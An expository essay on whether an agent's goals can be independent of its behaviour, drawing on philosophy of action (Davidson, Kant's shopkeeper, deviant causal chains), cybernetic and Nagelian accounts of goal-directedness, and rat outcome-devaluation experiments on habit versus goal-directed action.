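# Goals and behaviour: whether an agent's goals can be independent of what it does

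## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about. The agent may be a person or an animal, and some writers also count companies, research fields and computer programs as agents. People usually infer one another's goals from behaviour. For example, someone who runs after a bus presumably wants to get on it. The inference can fail because different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and some goals may not affect behaviour at all. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied these possibilities, but they do not always mean the same thing by "goal" or "behaviour".

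A woman walks to the railway station every weekday morning. She may be going to catch a train, getting exercise, or meeting a friend who works in the ticket office. Or she may no longer have a goal, because she caught a train there for years, changed jobs, and still makes the walk out of habit. A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that the agent does not adjust when the value of the result changes. A neighbour watching her would see the same walk in all four cases.

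### Four senses of "behaviour"

The neighbour sees a single act on one Tuesday. If the neighbour keeps watching, the acts add up to a behavioural record, which is what observers have actually seen an agent do. Such records now exist for whole cities. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Trip Inference Model of Purposes and Socio-Economic Attributes*, used a month of smart-card data from Shenzhen's buses, covering almost 13 million users. Each entry holds a card number, a route, and the times and places of boarding and alighting, but not the reason for the trip. To infer the reasons, the researchers trained a model on a face-to-face survey, in which 5,996 bus users had given the purposes of 20,802 trips, and then applied it to the card data. The model inferred purposes with 92.7% accuracy. The task was easier than it sounds, because the researchers had merged eleven purposes into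 four, none of which was exercise or habit, and trips to work or home made up 89.9% of the survey.

A policy is a rule that gives what an agent does in every situation of a specified environment, including situations that never arise, so it covers more than a record does. The woman's policy might be to walk to the station if it is open and to take a bus to the next one if it is closed. In a year without closures, her record shows her following only the first half of that rule. Whether two agents have the same policy can depend on which environment is specified. If it includes no closures and nothing else that would stop or divert her, the woman who wants a train and the woman who wants exercise have the same policy.

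Her dispositions are what she would do if her circumstances, options or beliefs were different, whether or not anyone has listed the differences in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a glass, which has the disposition to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. In general, nothing that an object actually does is necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. So four women with identical records can still differ in this respect, and the ones in the example plainly do. Suppose that each has only the one motive:

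| Why she walks | The station closes | She comes to believe that her friend has moved away | She comes to believe that the walk does her health no good |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch a train | Goes to the next station | Walks as before | Walks as before |
| For exercise | Walks to the locked gate and back | Walks as before | Stops |
| To meet a friend | Arranges to meet elsewhere | Stops | Walks as before |
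| From habit | Walks to the locked gate and back | Walks as before | Walks as before, at least for a while |

An observer can tell whether the woman wants exercise or is acting from habit only if her beliefs about her health change. Closing the station would not distinguish the two, so the observer has to choose the right change to test to learn her goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several counterexamples to defining a disposition by a plain conditional. Under such a definition, the woman is disposed to go to the next station when hers closes if, and only if, she would go there were hers to close. A fragile glass in packing material still seems disposed to break when struck, yet it would not break if someone struck it now, because the packing would prevent it. A dead electrical wire may be attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch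 it. The wire would then conduct if touched, although, being dead, it is not disposed to. (Some philosophers defend the plain conditional by redescribing the cases, saying for example that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing.) Closing the station to test the woman's disposition could likewise block the disposition or create it. The police may have closed the whole street, so that she turns back whatever she wants, or the notice on the gate may give her a new goal, such as complaining to the railway company, that she did not have when she left home.

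Something close to the first column of the table happened in London. A strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied 6,946 commuters who had made the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. By 14 February, a week after normal service returned, the share who had switched to a different journey was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among disrupted commuters than among the rest. The range comes from different ways of deciding who was disrupted, and the researchers think the true figure is near the top. They attribute the difference to commuters who had not known of a better route until the strike made them look for one. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which supports this explanation.

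If that is right, these people wanted a tolerable journey to work both before and after, and only their information changed. Ten days of perfectly regular travel had not shown who would switch. The cards do not record motives, so this explanation depends on inferring people's preferences from their choices.

### Goals, beliefs and utility functions

Psychologists and philosophers differ on whether a goal must, by definition, affect behaviour. The International Encyclopedia of Communication's *Goals, Cognitive Aspects of* (2008) defines a goal as a future state of affairs that a person wishes to attain or maintain. A person can wish for something without acting on it, although the same entry describes regulating behaviour as the core function of goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) defines having a goal as being in a mental state that orients behaviour towards what is likely to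 achieve it. This definition rules out a goal with no bearing on behaviour. It seems better to leave the question open at the start, and to read "trying to bring about" loosely enough that the meaning of "goal" does not exclude one that never leads to action.

Philosophers write more often about desire, a broader notion than a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Janet, who craves a yellow mango and has none in the house, but is not trying to get one because she is unwilling to go shopping. The entry also distinguishes occurrent desires, which are currently playing a part in a person's mind, from standing desires, which are not. The woman who means to catch the 8.05 still has, while she is asleep, a standing desire to catch it.

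A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not be conscious, considered or correct. Beliefs and goals produce action together. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Neither the desire nor the belief would have moved her alone. For the same reason, a belief does not produce any particular behaviour by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off. The woman's walk likewise depends on her believing that trains stop at this station.

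A final goal (philosophers also say "intrinsic") is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that the agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Catching the train is almost certainly an instrumental goal. The woman wants to be at work, perhaps for the salary, and wants the salary for her children or for a boat. So an observer who has correctly established that she walks in order to catch a train still knows very little about her final goals. A goal can also be both final and instrumental. The entry on desire gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep.

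Economists and computer scientists usually represent goals by numbers. A utility function assigns a score to each outcome, with higher scores for outcomes that the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get such scores from preferences alone, provided that the preferences are consistent and extend to gambles. Let catching the train score 1 and staying at home score 0. Offer the woman a choice between taking the bus for certain and a gamble that gives her the train with probability *p* and leaves her at home otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* = 0.7, the bus scores

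0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary; 20 and 120 would have worked as well, with the bus at 90. The scores represent the pattern of her preferences, but this does not mean she has any such numbers in her head.

A reward function is similar and is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. It scores intermediate steps as well as final results, and in a board game it can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Scores of either kind may not capture everything that people call a goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that reward signals cannot fully express some meaningful goals.

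### Predicting an act and explaining it

A goal attribution is an observer's claim that an agent has a certain goal, and it may be false. Observers attribute goals quite freely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that a whole research field can have a goal that it never explicitly set and that onlookers can reasonably infer from what it does. Observers attribute goals partly to predict behaviour, and according to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), people's ability to predict complex agents depends on doing so.

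Much ordinary behaviour, though, can be predicted without any hypothesis about goals. Song et al. (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of mobile-phone records, which gave the nearest phone mast whenever a person used the phone. They had no information about anyone's motives or plans. For each hour of the week, they found the place where each person most often was. On average the person was there about 70% of the time, which is a good result for a method that uses only past locations. They also calculated the highest accuracy any method could reach, given how regular each person's movements were. The typical person's whereabouts in a given hour carried about 0.8 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 equally likely places. This put the limit at about 93%, which no method in the study reached.

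The neighbour can likewise predict that the woman will be on Station Road at a quarter to eight. Explaining the walk means saying why it happens, and on the usual account, an explanation by goal and belief also implies what the agent would have done without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces this account to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that an agent's desire and belief explain an action by causing it. If the woman walks because she wants the train and believes that it leaves from this station, then, other things being equal, she would not have set out if she had lacked either the desire or the belief. The timetable method doesn't imply anything about what she would have done otherwise, and it doesn't help predict what she will do on the first morning the station is closed.

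According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson also insisted on causes because a person may have many reasons for doing what she did, and only one of them may be the reason she did it. The woman might like trains, exercise and her friend equally well, but on a given morning be walking only for the train. Theories of action differ on what makes her walk a pursuit of that goal when it also fits the others.

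### Two claims of independence

"Goals are independent of behaviour" can mean two things. The many-goals claim is that the same behaviour can come from many goals. The no-difference claim is that an agent can have a goal that makes no difference to its behaviour, meaning the agent would have behaved the same way without that goal if everything else had been the same.

The many-goals claim can be true even when every goal affects what the agent does. Whichever of the three goals the woman has, she leaves the house because of it and would stay in without it. The no-difference claim concerns what a single agent does with and without a particular goal. Suppose she walks to the station to catch the train and would also like to see her friend, who is in the ticket office every morning. If she lost interest in seeing the friend, she would still walk to the station to catch the train.

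Both claims are true of the woman's record. Her walks are equally consistent with wanting to catch a train, get exercise or see a friend, and she would have walked on the same mornings without the wish to see the friend. Neither claim is true of her dispositions, because the table distinguishes the three goals by what she would do in other circumstances, and the wish also affects what she would do. If her employer told her to work from home for a week, she would still walk to the station if she wished to see the friend, but not otherwise. For policies, the answer depends on the environment. Both claims are true if the environment contains no closures, weeks at home or other changes that would reveal the difference, but adding one such change can make either claim false.

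One example cannot show that different goals always give an agent different dispositions. Two goals might lead the agent to act the same way in all circumstances, and a goal might have no effect on what the agent would do in any of them. The many-goals claim, that one behaviour can serve many goals, also varies in strength. A walk to the station serves a handful of purposes, while convergent behaviour, such as staying alive, would serve a wide range of final goals.

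Anyone arguing for either claim therefore has to say whether they mean an agent's dispositions or the record of what it did. Identical dispositions imply identical records only when circumstances and beliefs are also the same, and identical records don't imply identical dispositions. If two goals produced exactly the same dispositions, two women who had them would leave the same record, given the same circumstances and beliefs. But two women could leave the same record over thirty years and still have different dispositions, if nothing in that time brought out the difference. Evidence that many goals fit a record, however long, therefore does not show that they would all still fit the agent's behaviour if circumstances changed. Likewise, an experiment that separates two goals by changing the circumstances does not refute the claim that both fitted the earlier record.

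## What makes behaviour the pursuit of a goal

Suppose the woman walking to the station wants only to catch her train. Her walk still fits the goals of getting exercise and seeing her friend, but she isn't pursuing either. Pursuit is behaviour that occurs because it serves a goal, but it is hard to say what "because" means here. From the 1940s, a group of philosophers and scientists, interested partly in the new self-guiding weapons, hoped to find the answer in the pattern of the behaviour itself.

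### Correction by feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose without looking inside the object that has it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they made the account more specific by describing negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does next. Signals from the goal restrict any output that would carry the object past the goal.

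A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism pursues a goal, but a clock does not, because its hands, though orderly in their movement, are not moving towards any final condition. Clockmakers build clocks for a purpose, so a designer's purpose isn't enough to give a machine a purpose of its own. It may not be necessary either. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), a short book on goals and functions, mentions a later argument by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm.

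The account also explained one way the pursuit of a goal can fail. If a machine corrects its course too strongly, it overshoots, then overcorrects in the other direction, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient can easily sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

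Fast movements fit the feedback account less well. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for signals from its eyes to reach its muscles in time to alter the strike. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal has to direct it at some time. The two statements are compatible if it is enough for the snake to see the frog before it strikes. But then feedback no longer has to correct the movement, and the flight of a carefully aimed stone would seem to count as purposeful too.

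### Persistence and plasticity

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite, in 1953, and Ernest Nagel, in 1961, described a more general pattern that can arise from feedback or in other ways. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if the system can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A hunting falcon shows both properties, because it can reach its prey from different starting points and changes its flight if the prey runs. An observer can test for either property by putting the system in different situations, without knowing how it works inside.

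Nagel defined goal-directedness formally. Suppose a system S is in state G, and its parts are in states A, B and C. A "primary variation" is a change in one of these three states that would take S out of G if the other two stayed the same. S is directed towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S stays in G or heads back to it. The wider the range of variations for which this holds, the more strongly directed S is. The usual example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water from the blood faster and its muscles release less water into it.

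A marble in a bowl passes the test, because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. Nagel did not want to say that marbles have goals, so he added that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. His model was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the steam supply of an engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the two are linked only by the way the machine is put together. The forces that displace the marble and bring it back are linked by the laws of motion, so the marble does not meet the added condition.

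In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considered several readings of this condition and found that each includes or excludes too much. If the system need only have two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature changes the band's length and gravity does not fix the temperature. If two independent forces must restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies once someone puts a magnet underneath it. If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones, the kidneys and muscles fail to qualify, because the two kinds of force match in a healthy animal. Nagel's last version made an exception for matching that the system's own structure brings about. But a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on structure, since the marble would not return if the bowl were smashed, so this version lets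 in the marble too.

Some philosophers accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. Bedau objects that almost every process that settles into equilibrium would then have a goal, and that a faulty system would be directed at the wrong goal. The second objection seems more serious. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a bad sensor and keeps the room at 25 through every change in the weather. It is persistent and plastic with respect to 25 degrees, so on this account its goal is 25 degrees and it is not failing at anything.

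### Missing goals and multiple goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two objections, in 1959 and 1963, that concern failure more directly. One is that an agent can seek what does not exist. A torpedo receives signals from the ship it chases, but a chemist searching for a nonexistent element receives none from the element. If behaviour had to be guided by feedback from its target to count as pursuit, nobody could pursue something that does not exist. Appealing to plasticity does not solve the problem, because there cannot be several routes to an outcome that never occurs. The same difficulty arises when the goal exists but the agent never reaches it. Scheffler gave the example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that stays shut. The dog is surely trying to get out, though it never shows that it can get out by any route.

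The natural response is to stop requiring that the behaviour reach its goal, but this raises Scheffler's other objection, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Catching a mouse would have shown what the cat was after, but the crouch alone fits waiting for a mouse as well as other hypotheses, such as waiting for a bird. *Teleology* gives another example, in which a baby cries in the night while its parents sleep. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle.

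An ordinary observer can say that there was a right answer and that the parents missed it. Someone who holds that goals consist in patterns of behaviour can't say this so easily, because the pattern that occurred fits all the candidate goals. On that view, the behaviour leaves unsettled what the goal is, as well as what anyone knows about it. A behavioural theory therefore seems to have to either require success, which rules out agents who fail, or drop that requirement and lose its means of saying what those agents were failing to do.

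An obvious solution is to consider what the agent would have done. On this proposal, the cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one through persistent effort had one appeared. This makes a goal something like a disposition, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, argues that it brings the familiar problems of dispositions with it. Suppose the owner would have put down some salmon just as the mouse came out. The cat would have gone for the salmon, although it had been waiting for the mouse until then. Or suppose there is a hard frost outside the cave. The dog might feel the cold when the door opened and decide to stay, although it had been pawing to get out.

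One repair is to add that the cat keeps the relevant psychological and physical properties it had while crouching. That deals with the salmon, but not with interference from outside. A bird of prey might always wound its quarry and never kill it, because unusual shadows disorientate it. With its own properties unchanged, it would wound its quarry in the same way on any similar day, yet it is trying to kill. One could exclude all obstacles, but nobody can list them in advance. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the proposal amounts to the claim that the bird would kill its prey unless something stopped it, which is true of everything.

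Scheffler described a case that raises the opposite problem. If a bowl of cream had appeared in front of the cat, the cat would have gone for that too. This conditional is as true as the one about the mouse, so the proposal implies that the crouching cat has the goal of getting cream.

Perhaps these are the wrong conditionals to consider. What the cat would do if cream appeared shows that it likes cream, but not why it is crouching. A better question is whether the cat would still be crouching there if it had no taste for cream. Presumably it would, and it would leave if it came to believe that the mice had gone. This comparison identifies the mouse as the goal, but only by referring to what the cat wants and believes, and the behavioural theorists had hoped to define goals without such terms.

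Tugby instead suggests that directedness towards a goal may be a real property of some systems, which explains what they would do and which no set of conditionals can replace. On this view, unlike on the behavioural theory, the cat can be after the mouse whether or not its behaviour shows it. But this doesn't yet explain what about the cat makes its crouching directed at a mouse rather than cream.

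### A goal represented inside the agent

In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams tried to rescue the feedback account by distinguishing between a torpedo's target, which is outside it, and the reading on its instruments, which is inside. He argued that a system with negative feedback compares its state with an internal representation of the goal. In a thermostat, the position of the dial represents the target temperature whether or not the room ever reaches it, so the representation can fix the goal even when the system fails. This also seems to answer both of Scheffler's objections, because the chemist can have the idea of an element that does not exist, and the cat can be waiting with the idea of a mouse but not of a bird.

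One problem is that simple machines may no longer count as pursuing goals. A person can read a thermostat's dial as representing 20 degrees, but the theory needs the thermostat itself to represent 20 degrees, since otherwise its goal would depend on who is reading the dial. Andrew Woodfield, in his 1976 book on the subject, treated talk of simple machines having goals as an analogy with minds. On that view, people and cats pursue goals in the full sense and thermostats only resemble them. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the single account of organisms and machines that made the feedback theory attractive.

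*Teleology* raises a further problem. To represent a missing element or an absent mouse, a state has to be about something that isn't there. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, and it is far from clear that anyone can explain it without using notions such as purpose. If nobody can, the theory has explained goals in terms of something that depends on goals.

The reply also gives up the idea that behaviour determines the goal. Two cats might crouch in the same way, and even be ready to chase the same things, while representing different goals. Having a representation is not enough either. A cat can have a mouse in mind while it crouches to keep out of the wind. The woman walking to the station may be picturing her friend in the ticket office but going only to catch the train. A representation makes her walk a pursuit only if it is connected with the walk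 in some further way.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer, even a child, the same price. He may do this from duty, or because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant held that the fair price alone is no reason to think the shopkeeper acts from duty.

Suppose this shopkeeper sincerely believes that he ought to be honest and also knows that honesty pays. He then has two reasons to charge the same price. When the child comes in, he charges that price, but this time he does it only for the profit. His sense of duty gives him a reason to charge that price, but it is not why he charges it.

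Davidson's 1963 claim that reasons are causes rests on this possibility. He was opposing the view that explaining an action by a reason means showing that the action was reasonable given the agent's beliefs and desires. He objected, in a passage quoted in the teaching notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, that this view leaves out what makes one of a person's reasons "the reason why he did it". The shopkeeper's sense of duty makes the fair price just as reasonable as the profit does, so if only the profit explains the price, explaining an action must involve more than showing that it was reasonable. Davidson saw no serious candidate for the missing element except causation.

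Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) traces one of their main arguments to Ludwig Wittgenstein. The argument is that causal claims depend on laws and induction, whereas people usually know why someone acted without knowing any serious laws. Davidson accepted that explaining an action does not involve laws in the way that explanation in natural science does, but he denied that this made the explanation any less causal.

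Davidson argues by elimination, so his argument depends on the claim that there is no alternative. Capraru sides with Davidson in *Why are people often rational?*, but thinks that there are alternatives. In his example, Amelie has two reasons to go to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol. According to Carl Ginet, meeting Carol is her reason because she makes the trip with the intention of meeting Carol by making it, and this intention need not have caused her to go. George Wilson and Scott Sehon say that she travels in order to meet Carol, and that this "in order to" cannot be reduced to causes.

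Capraru replies with a different argument, that people very often do what they have reason to do, which is to be expected if reasons help to cause actions but a remarkable coincidence if they don't. Wilson answered that it is simply a fundamental fact about agents that they would not even try to act without some objective in view, but this seems to restate what needs explaining. Capraru's argument makes it likely that reasons cause actions in general. Showing that causation also distinguishes Carol from Steve on a particular trip takes a further step, and Capraru keeps the two claims separate.

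Ginet's proposal also has some difficulty with the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper may intend the fair price to serve both his duty and his profits, and sincerely say so, although the thought of duty had no influence on what he charged. Judged by the accompanying intention, he acted for two reasons, though only one influenced the price. Defenders of Ginet could answer that both were his reasons. But Davidson asked which of them moved him, and an intention that merely accompanies the act doesn't seem to settle that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002), the view that explanations by reasons are somehow causal remains dominant.

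### The climber

Davidson himself raised the best-known objection to using this as a definition. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The wish and the belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. Yet in the words quoted in *On deviant causal chains* (2009), "he never chose to loosen his hold", and he did not do it intentionally.

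The climber's desire and belief together gave him a reason to loosen his hold, and they caused his hands to loosen, but he was not pursuing his goal when that happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* compares a version of the case to a muscle twitch or a gust of wind. Philosophers call the sequence of causes from the desire to the slipping rope a deviant causal chain.

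A chain can also go wrong after the agent has started to act. In a 1966 example from Roderick Chisholm, a man wants to kill his uncle for the inheritance. The thought agitates him so that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He was driving intentionally, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. It helps here to require that the result come about more or less as the agent planned, since the man's plan didn't include hitting a pedestrian by accident. The climber's case is harder because the chain goes wrong before he has done anything.

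One repair is to specify the mental cause more exactly. The climber had a wish and a belief but no intention, so perhaps the cause must be an intention. This requirement rules out Davidson's original case. But suppose the climber does decide to let go, and the decision horrifies him so much that his hands open before he can carry it out. His intention to let go has caused him to lose his grip, but he still hasn't let go on purpose.

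Another repair is to require that the intention control the movement directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm. She directly controls only the right arm. The philosopher Alfred Mele proposed that an intention must trigger and sustain an action without working through some other action of the agent's. The entry objects that people move their arms by contracting their muscles. If contracting a muscle counts as an action, as it does on Davidson's account, then nearly all ordinary movements fail Mele's condition. Some philosophers reply that the action is the person's moving of the arm, which begins before the muscles contract, and that the visible movement is only its effect.

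Even if that reply works, the condition doesn't obviously exclude the climber, because the attack of nerves that comes between his decision and his loosened grip is not an action. To forbid other intermediate steps too, the theory would have to say which ones are still allowed, because every ordinary movement has intermediate steps in the brain, the nerves and the muscles.

Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, discusses both of these strategies and a third, named after Paul Grice. Grice met a similar problem in explaining perception, where an object can cause an experience in an abnormal way. He identified the normal way by examples and left specialists to describe it. For action, the right connection between intentions and movements would be whatever connects them in clear cases of intentional action, and physiologists could fill in the details. But picking out the clear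 cases requires the distinction that the theory was supposed to explain. It is also uncertain how such a theory would apply to an animal or a machine whose insides work differently.

The most informative repair may be to bring feedback back in and require the intention to guide the movement as it happens, correcting it when it strays. If the rope had caught on the climber's glove, his trembling hands would not have adjusted to free it, but a man letting go on purpose would have shaken it loose. On this view, pursuit would be a kind of persistence after all, with the agent's own intention setting the target. That would also explain why the nervous trembling seems so unlike an action.

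This doesn't give a complete definition either. Nothing guides the snake's strike once it has begun, and people do some things just as fast. A neurologist could also satisfy the condition on a patient's behalf, by reading his intentions and stimulating his muscles to match them, adjusting the current whenever a limb went off course. The limbs would follow the patient's intentions closely, but it is doubtful whether he would be moving them himself. A definition could exclude outside helpers, but it might then also exclude a patient whose implant replaces a damaged nerve.

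Davidson's own answer was that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way", but he thought it hopeless to say what that way is. He notes in his introduction that his 1973 essay on the subject contradicts a 1963 footnote, which was optimistic about stating sufficient conditions. Keil argues that this pessimism contains a valuable insight, while *On deviant causal chains* holds that no general criterion is needed.

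The climber example shows that causation by a suitable desire and belief is not sufficient for pursuing a goal, but it doesn't show that such causation is unnecessary. It is therefore only a limited problem for a causal account of the difference between pursuing a goal and merely fitting it. Davidson's argument about the shopkeeper requires only that the motive he acts on is a cause of his behaviour and the other motive is not.

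### Two sufficient motives

Causal claims usually suggest a test. If the shopkeeper is honest because it pays, he should start overcharging when it stops paying. Capraru describes the corresponding test for Amelie: if her reason to meet Carol were removed and everything else stayed the same, including her reason to meet Steve, she would not go to Chicago. The test fails if Amelie is fond enough of Steve to go just to see him. She would then go even without a reason to meet Carol, and we would wrongly conclude that Carol had nothing to do with the original trip.

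Suppose the shopkeeper's two motives are each strong enough to keep him honest without the other. There are at least three possibilities. Both motives may be at work, each doing enough to produce the fair price. Or only the profit motive may be at work, with his sense of duty ready to take over if honesty stops being profitable. Or only his sense of duty may be at work, with the profit motive ready to take over if he stops caring about duty. Removing one motive leaves him honest in all three cases, and removing both makes him dishonest in all three. So we cannot distinguish these cases just by adding or removing motives and looking at the price.

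A more elaborate test can distinguish them. The experimenter first prevents any idle motive from taking effect, then removes a motive. The last two columns show what happens.

| What is moving him | Profit removed | Duty removed | Idle motive blocked, then profit removed | Idle motive blocked, then duty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both motives | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Profit, with duty in reserve | Honest | Honest | Overcharges | Honest |
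| Duty, with profit in reserve | Honest | Honest | Honest | Overcharges |

A counterfactual test can therefore express the difference between the three cases, but it is hard to carry out. To block an idle motive without disturbing an active one, the experimenter has to know what it is for a motive to be active in this shopkeeper, and be able to intervene at that point. Perhaps he thinks about his reputation each time he names a price, and about duty only when his reputation is not at stake. If so, there is a step in his thinking that the experimenter could try to interrupt. A list of his prices, actual and hypothetical, would reveal that step only if some of the hypothetical cases altered it.

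In practice, two motives seldom lead to exactly the same behaviour. A shopkeeper who is honest because it helps his trade might state the fair price a little more loudly when other customers are in the shop. Such details are good evidence of motive, and an observer who recorded only the price would miss them. But they depend on the person and may be absent.

The case also shows that the no-difference claim can be true of a goal the agent is pursuing. If the shopkeeper is acting for profit, with duty in reserve, he would have charged the child the same price without his sense of duty. But he would also have charged that price without the profit motive, because he would then have acted from duty. So finding that a goal made no difference to an act does not show that the agent wasn't acting for it.

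Kant doubted that the shopkeeper could reliably report the motive behind his action. He thought that even the most searching self-examination could not rule out a hidden motive of self-love in what looks like an act of duty.

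## Telling goal-directed action from habit by experiment

A rat cannot report why it presses a lever, so psychologists test whether it keeps pressing when conditions change. They call an action goal-directed if the animal does it less when the outcome loses value, and also when the action stops producing that outcome. Otherwise, they call it a habit.

The two changes correspond to the desire and the belief in philosophical accounts of action. A rat that presses to get food has to want the food and have something like a belief that pressing brings it, while a rat that presses out of habit needs neither.

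### Making the food worse

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for pellets may press because it has learned that pressing brings food, or only because each pellet has strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. It could press just as busily and look just as purposeful in either case. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate the two possibilities.

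Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which now produced nothing, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

Both groups had pressed for food in training and both had come to dislike a food, so neither the training nor a general upset explains the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rats in the experimental group had learned separately that pressing brought this food and that the food was now bad, and they had to combine the two.

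To create the aversion, experimenters make the animal ill after it eats. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, the rats being given the aversion each spent half an hour in an empty cage with 15 grams of sucrose pellets and were then immediately injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats had the same pellets but were injected with ordinary salt. The experimenters repeated this over three days. A gentler method, common in later work, is to let the animal eat its fill of the food just before the test.

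### Why the test has no food

If pellets kept arriving during the test, a rat that pressed would taste a pellet and find it disgusting. This would punish the pressing directly and weaken even a pure habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports this effect. In a test without food, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the controls, although they visited the food tray less, so the pellets had clearly lost their appeal. Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion that had received saline rather than the drug under study pressed less than the controls, so a test with food would have made their habit look like a goal-directed action.

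Leaving out the food causes a different problem, because animals also press less when a lever stops delivering food. Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, tested mice on two days, after feeding them either the reward or something else. The drop in pressing depended on which test came first, not on what the mice had eaten. A fall in pressing therefore means little without a comparison group or a balanced test order.

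The animal also has to know that the food has become worse, and one bout of illness may not be enough for it to learn this. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half learned the reverse order. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one half-hour session with sugar solution. Eight of them received lithium chloride immediately afterwards to make them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

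The two groups had behaved almost identically during the sugar session. The rats injected at once had performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 for the others. In the next day's test, without sugar, they performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often.

A further experiment suggests that it would be wrong to apply the criterion mechanically and call the first action a habit and the second goal-directed. This time every rat was ill straight after the sugar, and half of them could then taste it again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less. Apparently the rats had been working for the sugar all along, but did not find out that they no longer liked it until they tasted it again. The second action declined with or without this re-tasting, which Balleine and colleagues attribute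 to a more automatic influence on responses close to the food. If they are right, the second action may have been the less goal-directed of the two, even though it met the criterion. Another psychologist, Robert Rescorla, had found that pressing could fall without any re-tasting. Balleine and colleagues attribute his result to a difference in apparatus, since his rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food.

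### The same pressing with different causes

In 1982 Adams found that the effect of devaluing a food depends on the amount of training. Rats press less for the devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, according to the summary of this line of work in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens the link between the situation and the response until the situation alone triggers the response.

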